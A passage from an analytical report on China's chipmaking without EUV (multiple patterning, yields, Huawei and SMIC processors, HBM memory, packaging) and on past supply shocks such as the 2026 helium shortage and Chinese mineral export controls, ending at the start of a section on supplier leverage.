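1. prints a row of temporary lines at a pitch the machine can manage, such as 80 nm;
2. coats them with an even film, which covers their tops and both sides;
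3. etches the film away from the flat surfaces, so that only the strips on the sides remain;
4. removes the temporary lines, which leaves two strips for each original line, at a pitch of 40 nm.

In quadruple patterning, the fab treats the strips as new temporary lines and repeats the procedure, which gives four lines for each original one and a theoretical pitch of 20 nm.

Multiple patterning leaves traces in the finished chip. For the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and measured its layers under an electron microscope. Several of the middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, almost exactly the single-exposure limit. Two finer layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning, and the finest, at 32.5 nm, with quadruple patterning. The fins,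 thin upright strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current, lie on a grid of about 32 nm, a quarter of a printed pitch of 128 nm.

Each round of multiplication adds deposition, etching and cleaning. The strips also form closed loops around the temporary lines, so the fab needs more masks to cut them into separate wires, and each cut must land within a few nanometres of its target. The thickness of a film now determines the position and width of the wires, so small errors in thickness carry through to the chip. Ahmad and Wagner found that wire widths in the finest layer alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm, and that the trenches in that layer narrowed toward the bottom more than those in the layers above.

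Each extra step is also another chance to ruin a chip. If, hypothetically, each of 100 additional steps left 99.9 per cent of the chips intact, the fab would lose almost 10 per cent of its output. Extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from bare wafer to finished Huawei accelerator, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Repeated patterning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since packaging and queues also take time.

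An industry official told The Korea Herald that "the economics simply don't work" if a fab needs several exposures to match one EUV exposure. That is surely right for a foundry competing with TSMC for Apple's orders, but it is a weaker objection in China, where Huawei can't order from TSMC and the government wants domestic chips for reasons other than profit.

### Why large chips suffer most

Accelerators are much larger than phone chips, and defects punish size. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them all is

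yield = exp(−area × defect density)

These figures are illustrative, not measurements from any foundry. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 6 cm² accelerator die has a yield of exp(−0.6), or 55 per cent. At 0.4 defects per cm², its yield falls to exp(−2.4), or 9 per cent, while a 1.4 cm² phone chip still has a yield of 57 per cent. The same production line can therefore be good enough for phone chips but very poor for accelerators.

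Epoch AI uses the formula to calculate that if a 137 mm² Huawei Kirin phone chip had a yield of 70 per cent, an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12 per cent. Huawei seems to have made its accelerator dies smaller to address this problem. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the illustrative 0.4 defects per cm², that reduction would raise the yield from 7 to 20 per cent. Each wafer would also hold more dies, but each accelerator has less silicon to compute with.

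Real yields are usually somewhat higher than the formula's estimate. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers include spare circuits so they can disable a faulty section and sell the rest.

### What SMIC's chips look like inside

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), the analysis firm TechInsights identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030 and found it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner put its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV, has 107.7 million by the same measure, and N3P, which TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin, has roughly 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

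One of the measurements seems to put SMIC ahead of Intel, whose newest laptop processors have a finest wiring pitch of 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked, because that layer only connects parts within a small block of circuitry. Intel also delivers power from the back of the chip, so it doesn't need such tight wiring on the front. Performance is a more revealing comparison, and Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt to the Kirin core's 4.5. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

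SMIC can still increase transistor density somewhat with DUV lithography. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's N5, if SMIC used quadruple patterning on more layers. An N+5 with some wiring on the back of the wafer might reach 164 million. They consider each change plausible individually but expect the difficulties to accumulate, and TSMC will have more advanced nodes by then. SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, so China may soon depend less on SMIC.

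The Huawei name on an accelerator doesn't reliably indicate where its chips were made. TSMC made the original Ascend 910. Its successor, the 910B, has a much larger logic die, which SMIC is believed to make on its N+1 process, according to Tom's Hardware. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that analysts who took apart the newer 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Some of China's apparent progress in 2025 therefore came from foreign manufacturing that Huawei had obtained despite the controls.

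The Ascend 950 appears to be more Chinese-made. Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI both attribute its logic to SMIC's N+3 process, though Epoch AI relies on Huawei's specifications and a purported photograph, which are much weaker evidence than a dissected chip. The chip has two versions, the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT for training and generating text. The 950DT has about half the peak arithmetic performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100, but its memory is comparably fast.

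In March 2026, TechInsights argued in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. If the reports about the 950 are right, TechInsights was too pessimistic about whether Huawei would try, though it may still be right about the cost. Huawei's smaller dies are presumably a response to the yield problem. Huawei said in September that it could not make enough accelerators to meet domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Yield is only one possible reason, and memory is probably a bigger one.

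### Stacking memory

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each die and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias, the wires that connect one layer to the next. It grinds the wafers down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts them into dies, and stacks eight or twelve of these on a base die that controls the flow of data. HBM3E, the generation most accelerators use today, has 1,024 data lines per stack, and its successor, HBM4, has 2,048.

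Bonding the layers is one of the hardest parts. SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill, a method described in ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. The manufacturer tacks each die in place with heat, melts all the solder joints at once when the stack is complete, and fills the gaps with a liquid resin that hardens. Very thin dies bend when hot, and a single open joint or trapped bubble can spoil the stack. Heat from the finished stack must also escape through all those layers.

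CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has chosen the same method. It is established in ordinary memory, with 9 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Its progress in HBM has been much slower. In April, ZDNet Korea reported that CXMT was still ordering only enough materials for samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, although it had planned mass production for the first half of the year.

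By September CXMT had begun "risk production" of HBM3E, meaning small runs before the process is fully proven. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* names Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the designer Cambricon among the companies testing it, with commercial use possible in 2027. According to the Russian site CNews's *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), Reuters reported a month later that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix, and that the CXMT memory's performance was closer to that of SK hynix's HBM3.

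Success rates multiply across layers, so a modest difference in skill can produce a gap of this size. Suppose all the losses in an eight-die stack come from its layers and each layer is equally risky. A 25 per cent yield then means that each layer succeeds 84 per cent of the time, and a 70 per cent yield means 96 per cent. At 84 per cent per layer, CXMT's yield on a twelve-die stack would be only about 12 per cent. CXMT could therefore improve its output quickly if it learned to bond layers a little more reliably, but taller stacks will remain difficult for longer.

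Estimates of how far CXMT is behind depend on the milestone used. SK hynix and Samsung began commercial HBM3E production in 2024, about two years before CXMT's first small run. *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* (Asianet Newsable) cites people familiar with CXMT who put the overall gap at three to five years. The longer estimate seems more useful to a buyer, who needs reliable supply rather than a first sample. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

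### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says it already uses memory of its own design in the Ascend 950 series. The 950PR has 128 GB of HiBL 1.0 with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0 at 4 terabytes per second. Huawei has not named the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware describes CXMT as Huawei's partner, which would be the obvious choice.

HiBL, the memory in Huawei's 950PR, is probably not HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI notes that the chip has the same memory capacity as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, and that the memory in a purported photograph sits too far from the logic dies. It suspects something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. If so, Huawei has found a partial substitute for HBM by using the chip for work that needs less memory bandwidth. Reading a prompt needs less because the chip does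 a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic. Generating an answer needs more because the chip must read the model's parameters again and again, and slower memory would leave it idle.

The 950DT is therefore a better indicator of how scarce real HBM is in China. Its price has risen above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) because of the memory shortage, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000.

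Huawei's next design is more ambitious. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, the programme for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in 2027 includes a Huawei memory with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. Instead of stacking separate dies, Huawei bonds whole wafers face to face and then cuts them up. This allows very dense connections, but the manufacturer can't remove bad dies before bonding. To take another invented figure, if 80 per cent of the dies on each of five wafers worked, only 33 per cent of the stacks would have five good layers. A conference entry isn't evidence of yield or volume. The Ascend 960, due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of Huawei's memory, will be a better test.

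### Packaging and folded chips

A lithography machine can expose only about 850 mm² at once, so larger accelerators need several dies. A larger package can hold more of them. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times that area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Large packages warp more and have more joints that can fail.

US rules bar Huawei from TSMC's packaging lines, according to Tom's Hardware, but China has better alternatives in packaging than in lithography. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the state newspaper Global Times reports that JCET has developed packages that place dies side by side or stack them. The report covers only development, so it doesn't show that JCET can package large accelerators with a yield close to TSMC's.

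A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins copper pads directly, without solder, so the connections can be much closer together. China's flash memory maker YMTC already uses it in volume. Most of the tools come from abroad, but the export controls don't cover many of them, including EV Group's wafer bonders, and Chinese buyers seem to be taking advantage of that. According to Epoch AI, China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond single dies to wafers, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Besi also sells other packaging machines, so hybrid bonding doesn't account for all of the rise.

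Huawei hopes to make up for its lack of EUV with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two stacked dies. This shortens the wires and puts more transistors in the same footprint. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. It also reports that the chip uses 41 per cent less power or runs 13 per cent faster, but not both at once, since it measured the two gains at different voltages.

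Images of the Kirin 9050 Pro suggest that Huawei is starting cautiously with stacked dies (iXBT, *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы*, 2026). The processor has two dies of about 121 mm² each, presumably made on N+3 and N+2. One contains the main computing logic and the other memory and caches. AMD has stacked cache on processors in a similar way for years, and this is easier than dividing the logic itself between dies. Huawei reportedly uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that yields are low.

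The method will be harder to apply to accelerators. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone example, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. An accelerator also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, while a phone chip gives off perhaps 10. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030.

### Which tools China can replace

Bernstein Research puts Chinese toolmakers' share of China's wafer-tool market at 28 per cent in 2026 and forecasts 52 per cent in 2028, according to Soha. But most Chinese fabs make mature chips, so a toolmaker can win a large share of that market without selling anything that SMIC could use for its N+3 process. The order below, from easiest to hardest to replace, is therefore a judgement based on what Chinese products already do in volume production. The market shares below are CSET's figures for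 2024.

| Step | Chinese products in volume use | Still missing or only announced |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Commercial tools with 11% of the world dry-etching market | Proof of parity on the finest layers |
| Deposition | Commercial tools with 7% of the chemical and 10% of the physical vapour deposition market | Atomic layer deposition, with under 1% of the market |
| Design software | Huawei's own tools, used for several generations of phone chips | A full replacement for Synopsys or Cadence |
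| Inspection | Probably tools for less demanding layers | A rival to KLA for the finest patterns |
| Lithography | Simple i-line machines for less advanced chips | Immersion machines in volume; EUV beyond a prototype |

Repeated patterning should help Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA, which sells both etching and deposition tools, because each extra round requires more etching and deposition. But the thin, even films used to multiply the lines are usually made by atomic layer deposition, and Chinese firms sell hardly any tools for that process. A fab without EUV therefore needs more foreign tools for atomic layer deposition, and also for inspection, because it has to check the alignment of many more masks.

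Huawei lost access to American design software years ago and still brought the Kirin 9000s, 9010, 9020 and 9030 to market, but the substitute tools have limits. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of standard circuit blocks in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC's N6 offers both a compact and a fast one. They attribute this difference partly to weaker domestic tools. Peking University has developed prototype software for LogicFolding.

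Lithography is by far the hardest step for China to replace. IAPS finds that Chinese toolmakers have matched foreign ones only in simpler work such as packaging and testing, and that China still relies on stockpiled imports for lithography. Even the Global Times, which has reason to stress self-sufficiency, quotes the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang naming the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips therefore depend on Dutch immersion machines already in China, and on the spare parts and servicing that keep them running.

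## Supply disruptions: what happened when an input was cut off

Engineers agree that a chip factory cannot run without helium. In 2026 a war cut off about a third of the world's supply, and chip production kept growing. Engineering evidence shows why a factory can't use a different gas, but not whether it can buy helium elsewhere, outbid another industry for it, or use its stocks until supply returns. Past disruptions are the best evidence on those points. The useful questions about each one are how much supply buyers lost, how much they had in stock, how long they needed to find another source, what happened to the price, and whether chip output fell.

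### The loss of Qatar's helium

Helium conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Fabs use it to cool wafers, carry reactive chemicals during deposition and find leaks in vacuum chambers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. In CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, the president of Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of its fab's machines use the gas.

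Nearly all helium is a by-product of natural gas. The world produced roughly 190 million cubic metres of it in 2025, of which the United States supplied 81 million, Qatar 63 million, Russia 18 million, Algeria 11 million and Canada 6 million, according to Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*. These figures give a concentration index of about 3,050 by country, far below gallium's 9,804. But Rich Brooke, a former Air Liquide executive, told CBS News that chipmakers had traditionally qualified only two sources, Qatar and the American company Exxon.

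The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iranian strikes also hit Ras Laffan, the industrial hub where Qatar processes its gas. Tom's Hardware dates the strikes to 28 February, while most other accounts date them to March, possibly because there was more than one attack. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, stopped production and declared force majeure, which releases a supplier from its contracts when events make delivery impossible.

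The blockade of the strait reduced helium supply much more than the missile damage did. Qatar said the damage would cut its annual helium exports by 14 per cent and could take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. That is about 9 million cubic metres a year, or less than 5 per cent of world production. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) records that no Qatari liquefied natural gas (LNG) left the Gulf between the end of February and 10 May. Helium output falls when LNG output does. Hundreds of the special containers that carry liquid helium, each costing about $1 million, were also stuck in the region.

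The disruption has not ended. QatarEnergy was still producing very little LNG in October, though its chief executive said production could return to normal within weeks of the strait reopening, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026). Repairs to the two damaged LNG production lines will take until mid to late 2029, according to a December estimate in Qatar Day's *Qatar's First North Field East LNG Train to Begin Production in 2027* (2026).

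### Who was exposed

Taiwan was in the worst position of any large buyer. It got nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). That figure probably overstates how much helium Taiwan stood to lose, because the customs category includes other gases. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium alone at about 69 per cent. South Korea got 55 per cent of its rare-gas imports and 64.7 per cent of its helium from Qatar, so both countries depended heavily on Qatar by either measure.

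Taiwan had come to rely on Qatari helium for commercial reasons. A TSMC executive cited in *美氦氣供應躍市場大贏家* (United Daily News, 2026) said that Qatar's huge LNG industry made its helium among the cheapest in the world to produce. As with the refineries that closed because Chinese gallium was cheaper, no single buyer had much reason to pay extra for a safer mix of suppliers.

Qatar's gas also mattered to Taiwan as fuel, since much of the island's electricity comes from LNG and a fab with plenty of helium would still stop without power. On its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, TSMC said the government had secured enough LNG through at least May and was looking for more.

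### Stocks, rationing and new suppliers

Helium is hard to stockpile because suppliers ship it as a liquid near absolute zero, and most containers hold it for only 35 to 48 days before too much boils off. Early estimates therefore put chipmakers' supply at about six weeks. TSMC had more than two months of stock, according to a Liberty Times report cited by TrendForce, and it recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses at its leading fabs. Raising the recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent halves the amount a fab has to buy.

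The larger helium reserves were in underground salt caverns, including one that the industrial-gas company Linde opened in Beaumont, Texas, in 2025. Linde's cavern can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres), which is more than Qatar produces in a year, but it may not have been full when the war began. *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* cites Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the rating agency Moody's as saying that existing caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

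Suppliers began rationing within weeks. Airgas, an American subsidiary of Air Liquide, told one customer in March to expect a surcharge of $13.50 per hundred cubic feet and at most half its normal deliveries. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war and had tripled by the autumn. Most buyers had long-term contracts and did not pay the spot price, which may be why European prices had risen only about 20 per cent by July.

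The helium cuts affected some users more than others. One of Polar's three suppliers rationed its deliveries to the company, but the fab kept running. A University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium to cool its research magnets was offered half its usual amount and had to consider which machines to give up. Its backup supplier then warned that its own supply was about to run out. The laboratory needed helium as much as any fab did, but it had less money and suppliers gave it lower priority.

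Asian chipmakers turned to the United States, whose helium exports rose 70 per cent. United Daily News reports the change in rare-gas imports from customs data:

| Importer | Qatar's share, 2025 | Qatar's share, early 2026 | US share, 2025 | US share, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 88% | 30% | under 4% | nearly 60% |
| South Korea | 55% | 34% | 28% | 56% |

The "early 2026" figures cover January to June for Taiwan and January to May for South Korea. Both periods include the two months before the war and shipments already at sea when it began, so Qatar's share by early summer was presumably well below these averages.

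It is less clear whether switching to US helium made buyers safer. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns of a new dependence on one country. Taiwan's supplier concentration index fell from about 7,750 to 4,500, while South Korea's rose from about 3,800 to 4,300. But if Qatar's share continues to shrink, Taiwan may exchange one dominant supplier for another. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, and the US government sold its helium reserve in 2024. The US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials only in October 2026, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

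### China's helium ban

Other governments worsened the helium shortage by protecting their own supplies. Russia imposed export controls in April that run to the end of 2027 and cut its quotas for Asia to 40 per cent of the previous year's level, according to *晶片供應中的「無形推手」* (HK01, 2026). China then banned helium exports on 10 July.

The Commerce Ministry said China banned helium exports to ensure domestic supply, because it is a major importer (MOFCOM (2026)). This explanation is plausible. China produces less than 2 per cent of the world's helium and only about 15 per cent of what it uses. A ban would put little pressure on Taiwan, which got only about 5 per cent of its supply from China, or on South Korea, which got even less.

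Europe was more exposed, since China re-exported an estimated 16 per cent of its helium imports there between March and May. The European Union had banned Russian helium in 2024, so European buyers may well have been getting some Russian helium through China. Production statistics would not have shown this dependence on China because they count helium where it is extracted.

### What happened to chip output

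No company has reported closing a fab for lack of helium. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. Infineon and STMicroelectronics, two large European chipmakers, reported no impact by June. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November had still not heard of any plant shutting down.

TSMC's results also suggest that it had enough helium. Revenue rose 12 per cent between the first and second quarters, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and in the third quarter it was 50.9 per cent higher than a year before. Revenue also rises with prices, so capacity use is better evidence. TSMC used slightly more of its capacity in the second quarter than in the first, which would be hard with too little helium. Its smartphone revenue fell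 4 per cent in the second quarter, but TSMC was already warning of weak consumer demand because of expensive components, so a helium shortage is an unlikely cause.

The cost was small. GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026. The effect should be smaller still for advanced chips. Danish Faruqui, who runs the consultancy Fab Economics, told Business Today that a 2-nanometre wafer takes about 240 litres of helium. (The figure must refer to gas, though Faruqui calls it liquid, because at 240 litres of liquid each, a million wafers would use nearly all the world's annual helium output.) Airgas's surcharge would then add just over a dollar to the cost of a wafer that sells for well over $10,000.

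This illustrates the cost-share argument about cheap inputs. The chip industry uses between a fifth and a quarter of the world's helium, so the two-thirds of supply that remained could have met its needs about three times over. Chipmakers only had to outbid enough other users or be supplied ahead of them, and they had long-term contracts, priority from suppliers, and profit margins so high that the price hardly mattered.

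A helium shortage could still hurt chip production. The helium stored in caverns can be used only once, and nobody outside the gas companies knows how much is left. Losing American supply while Hormuz remained closed would remove most of the world's production. The shock is good evidence that chipmakers can survive losing a third of the world's helium for most of a year, but much weaker evidence that they could survive losing three-quarters.

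### China's controls on minerals

China's mineral controls differ from the helium shock because a government imposed them deliberately, and aimed several of them at one country. They arrived in stages:

| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for all exports of gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
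| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, plus certain industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The 2023 licences slowed direct shipments to the United States, but S&P Global reports that gallium and germanium continued to arrive through third countries, mainly Japan and South Korea. An analyst it quotes thinks Beijing used this period to identify who was re-exporting the metals. In December 2024, China banned sales of both metals to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls. It also prohibited re-exports to the United States and promised to monitor them closely.

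There are no reports that the ban stopped a chip factory. That was unlikely because the ban applied to only one destination, and most of the world's chips come from Taiwan, South Korea and other places that could still apply for licences. The ban was a greater threat to American manufacturers of power chips, infrared optics and radar, and it raised prices for buyers everywhere outside China.

The visible damage from the rare-earth controls of April 2025 was mostly in the car industry. The controls followed President Donald Trump's global tariffs and covered elements added to permanent magnets to keep them working when hot. Licences were slow to arrive. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week in May 2025, and Suzuki interrupted production of its Swift car in Japan. The controls also covered yttrium, which toolmakers use in coatings that protect etching chambers from plasma, but there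 is no record of a fab stopping for lack of it.

In October, China extended the rules to some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea later that month, and China suspended both the October rules and its ban on mineral exports to the United States for a year. Bloomberg credits the controls with helping to make Washington back down (*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, The Straits Times, 2026). That would make them the clearest example among these cases of a deliberate cutoff succeeding, although the pressure came from carmakers and other magnet users rather than from chip production.

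The truce has only partly restored trade. Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* finds that Chinese magnet shipments to the United States were 22 per cent lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before. Part of the later year came before the truce, but China's total magnet exports were also still down between December 2025 and April 2026. The customs data exclude magnets inside finished products. The United States imported about 450,000 electric cars in 2025, and at one or two kilograms of magnet per motor, these alone would have contained at least 450 tonnes of magnets.

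China has now extended both suspensions by about two months. On 9 November it prolonged the pause on the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it prolonged the pause on its ban on mineral exports to the United States to 27 January. An importer can use the time to build up stocks, but it is too short to justify a new refinery.

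The bar on American military users has stayed in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund made this point to VOA (2026), describing the extension as a pause in the US-specific restrictions, not an end to China's control system. A civilian importer can therefore get gallium with a licence, but a weapons maker cannot. It is uncertain how well the bar works, because civilian and military buyers use the same metal, which may pass through several companies before it reaches a chip. Suppliers that fear losing their Chinese licences still have a strong reason to refuse military orders.

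### Four shorter cases

**Japan and South Korea, 2019.** In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chemicals to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; certain photoresists; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in displays. Korea bought around nine-tenths of its photoresist and polyimide from Japan. Shipments of hydrogen fluoride almost stopped for a time, but Samsung and SK hynix kept their fabs running with stocks, photoresist from Belgium and, later, more hydrogen fluoride from Korean producers. Japan also approved some licences within weeks. By the time it lifted the controls in 2023, Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost a good deal of business. Japan never imposed a complete embargo, so it is not known how long Korea could have lasted without Japanese photoresist.

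**Ukrainian neon, 2022.** The lasers in DUV lithography machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped work when Russia invaded. Prices rose several-fold, but fabs did not report lost output. Chipmakers had built up stocks and learned to use less neon after an earlier price spike, which followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. China and South Korea also expanded production, which was possible because large steelworks can recover neon from the air they separate for oxygen.

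**Spruce Pine quartz, 2024.** Manufacturers melt silicon for wafers in crucibles of very pure quartz, and most of the best quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024 and closed both mining companies' operations. Sibelco, the larger producer, began restarting about two weeks later. Crucible makers had enough stock to last longer than that, and wafer production continued. Of the four cases, this one probably involved the most concentrated input by market share, but it was also the shortest interruption. It was too short to show much about what would happen if the mines closed for a year.

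**Nexperia, 2025.** Nexperia is a Chinese-owned Dutch company that sells simple chips for a few cents each. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at the company, citing concern about its management and the loss of technology. A few days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Nexperia's European fabs could still make wafers, but too few finished chips reached customers. Honda stopped or cut production at several North American factories, and other carmakers and suppliers reduced output or warned that they might have to. China began granting exemptions in November, after its trade truce with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended the order later that month.

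Nexperia's parts were the least technically advanced of the inputs covered here, but their loss did the most obvious harm to factories. Many companies make similar diodes and transistors, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it in a braking system or engine controller, which can take months. Carmakers also held little stock because they thought these parts were too common to run out.

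### Why some losses hurt more than others

The cases compare as follows, with "none reported" meaning only that no company or analyst has publicly identified a loss:

| Disruption | Supply affected | What buyers used instead | Production lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals for Korea, 2019 | Three chemicals, mainly from Japan | Stocks, licences, other producers | None reported |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Stocks, other producers, lower use | None reported |
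| Quartz, 2024 | Most of the purest supply, for about two weeks | Stocks | None reported |
| Gallium and germanium, 2023–25 | Direct Chinese sales to the US | Stocks and re-exports | None reported |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Chinese exports awaiting licences | Stocks, then licences | Cars |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Finished chips from its Chinese plants | Limited stocks, slow switch to other parts | Cars |
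| Helium, 2026 | About a third of world supply | Stocks, US gas, recycling | None reported |

Buyers were safe when their stocks lasted until supply resumed or they found a replacement, and in trouble when stocks ran out first. This timing mattered more than the share of supply lost. Chipmakers coped with losing half their neon because they had large stocks, and in the quartz case the interruption was short. Carmakers struggled without cheap transistors from one company, Nexperia, because they had neither large stocks nor a short interruption.

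How easily one supplier's product can replace another's also matters a great deal. Helium from Texas is the same element as helium from Qatar, so a chipmaker switching suppliers mostly has to check its purity and arrange delivery. A replacement transistor that differs slightly in size or in its response to heat may require a redesigned circuit board. Photoresist is more like the transistor than helium in how hard it is to replace, which is one reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from how Korea avoided serious disruption in 2019.

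Chipmakers could also outbid other buyers. The University of Chicago's experience suggests that the chip industry looked resilient partly because it shifted the shortage onto other buyers. This works only while there are other buyers it can outbid.

After an accident such as a mine flood, the owner usually wants to reopen as soon as possible. A government that restricts supply deliberately can instead let buyers believe that supply is about to return, shorten its waivers to two months, or close a re-export route after watching how it works. But withholding supply also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers, as Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers discovered. China therefore has reason to keep its mineral licences flexible if it wants to retain its leverage.

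Two features of these cases make the record look better than it might otherwise. Some buyers had prepared because of an earlier scare, as with neon after 2014. The helium shock also came during an unusually strong boom in AI chips, when fabs had strong reason to pay even very high prices for the gas. A fab with thin margins in a weak market might not have done so. Companies also have little incentive to announce small losses of output.

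### The untested cases

Losing ASML's EUV machines would be unlike any of these disruptions. No other producer could increase output, and no other industry uses the machines, so a chipmaker could get more only by taking them from another chipmaker. The effects would be slow at first and would reach new fabs before existing ones, because installed machines would keep working as long as they had spare parts and servicing. If those were cut off too, existing production would begin to fail.

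China has gone without EUV machines since the Dutch government blocked their sale in 2019. Chinese fabs had never built their production around the machines, so they lost an opportunity to advance rather than a process they were already using. Their reliance on repeated DUV patterning is good evidence of the disadvantages of being denied EUV, but it doesn't show how long TSMC could maintain its output if ASML stopped supporting it.

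Losing Taiwan's foundries would be worse still, because it would cut off the finished processors themselves. In every case above, the fabs remained intact and only had to replace an input. Chip designers could not replace TSMC that way, because there is little advanced capacity elsewhere. Their money would mainly help them outbid one another for that capacity, and they would have to adapt their designs to another company's process.

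New capacity would take years. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told investors in July that it takes more than five years to develop a leading-edge technology, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. Rebuilding an existing process in another country might be quicker, but only with TSMC's engineers and enough new machines. The longest shortage that chipmakers survived in these cases was much shorter than five years, and their fabs were still working.

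## Theory and simulation: supplier leverage and the loss of Taiwan's output

No government has ever cut the world off from Taiwan's foundries, or TSMC off from ASML, so economists and political scientists have relied on theories of who gains power from a chokepoint and simulations of what losing Taiwan's output would cost.

### Trade dependence as power

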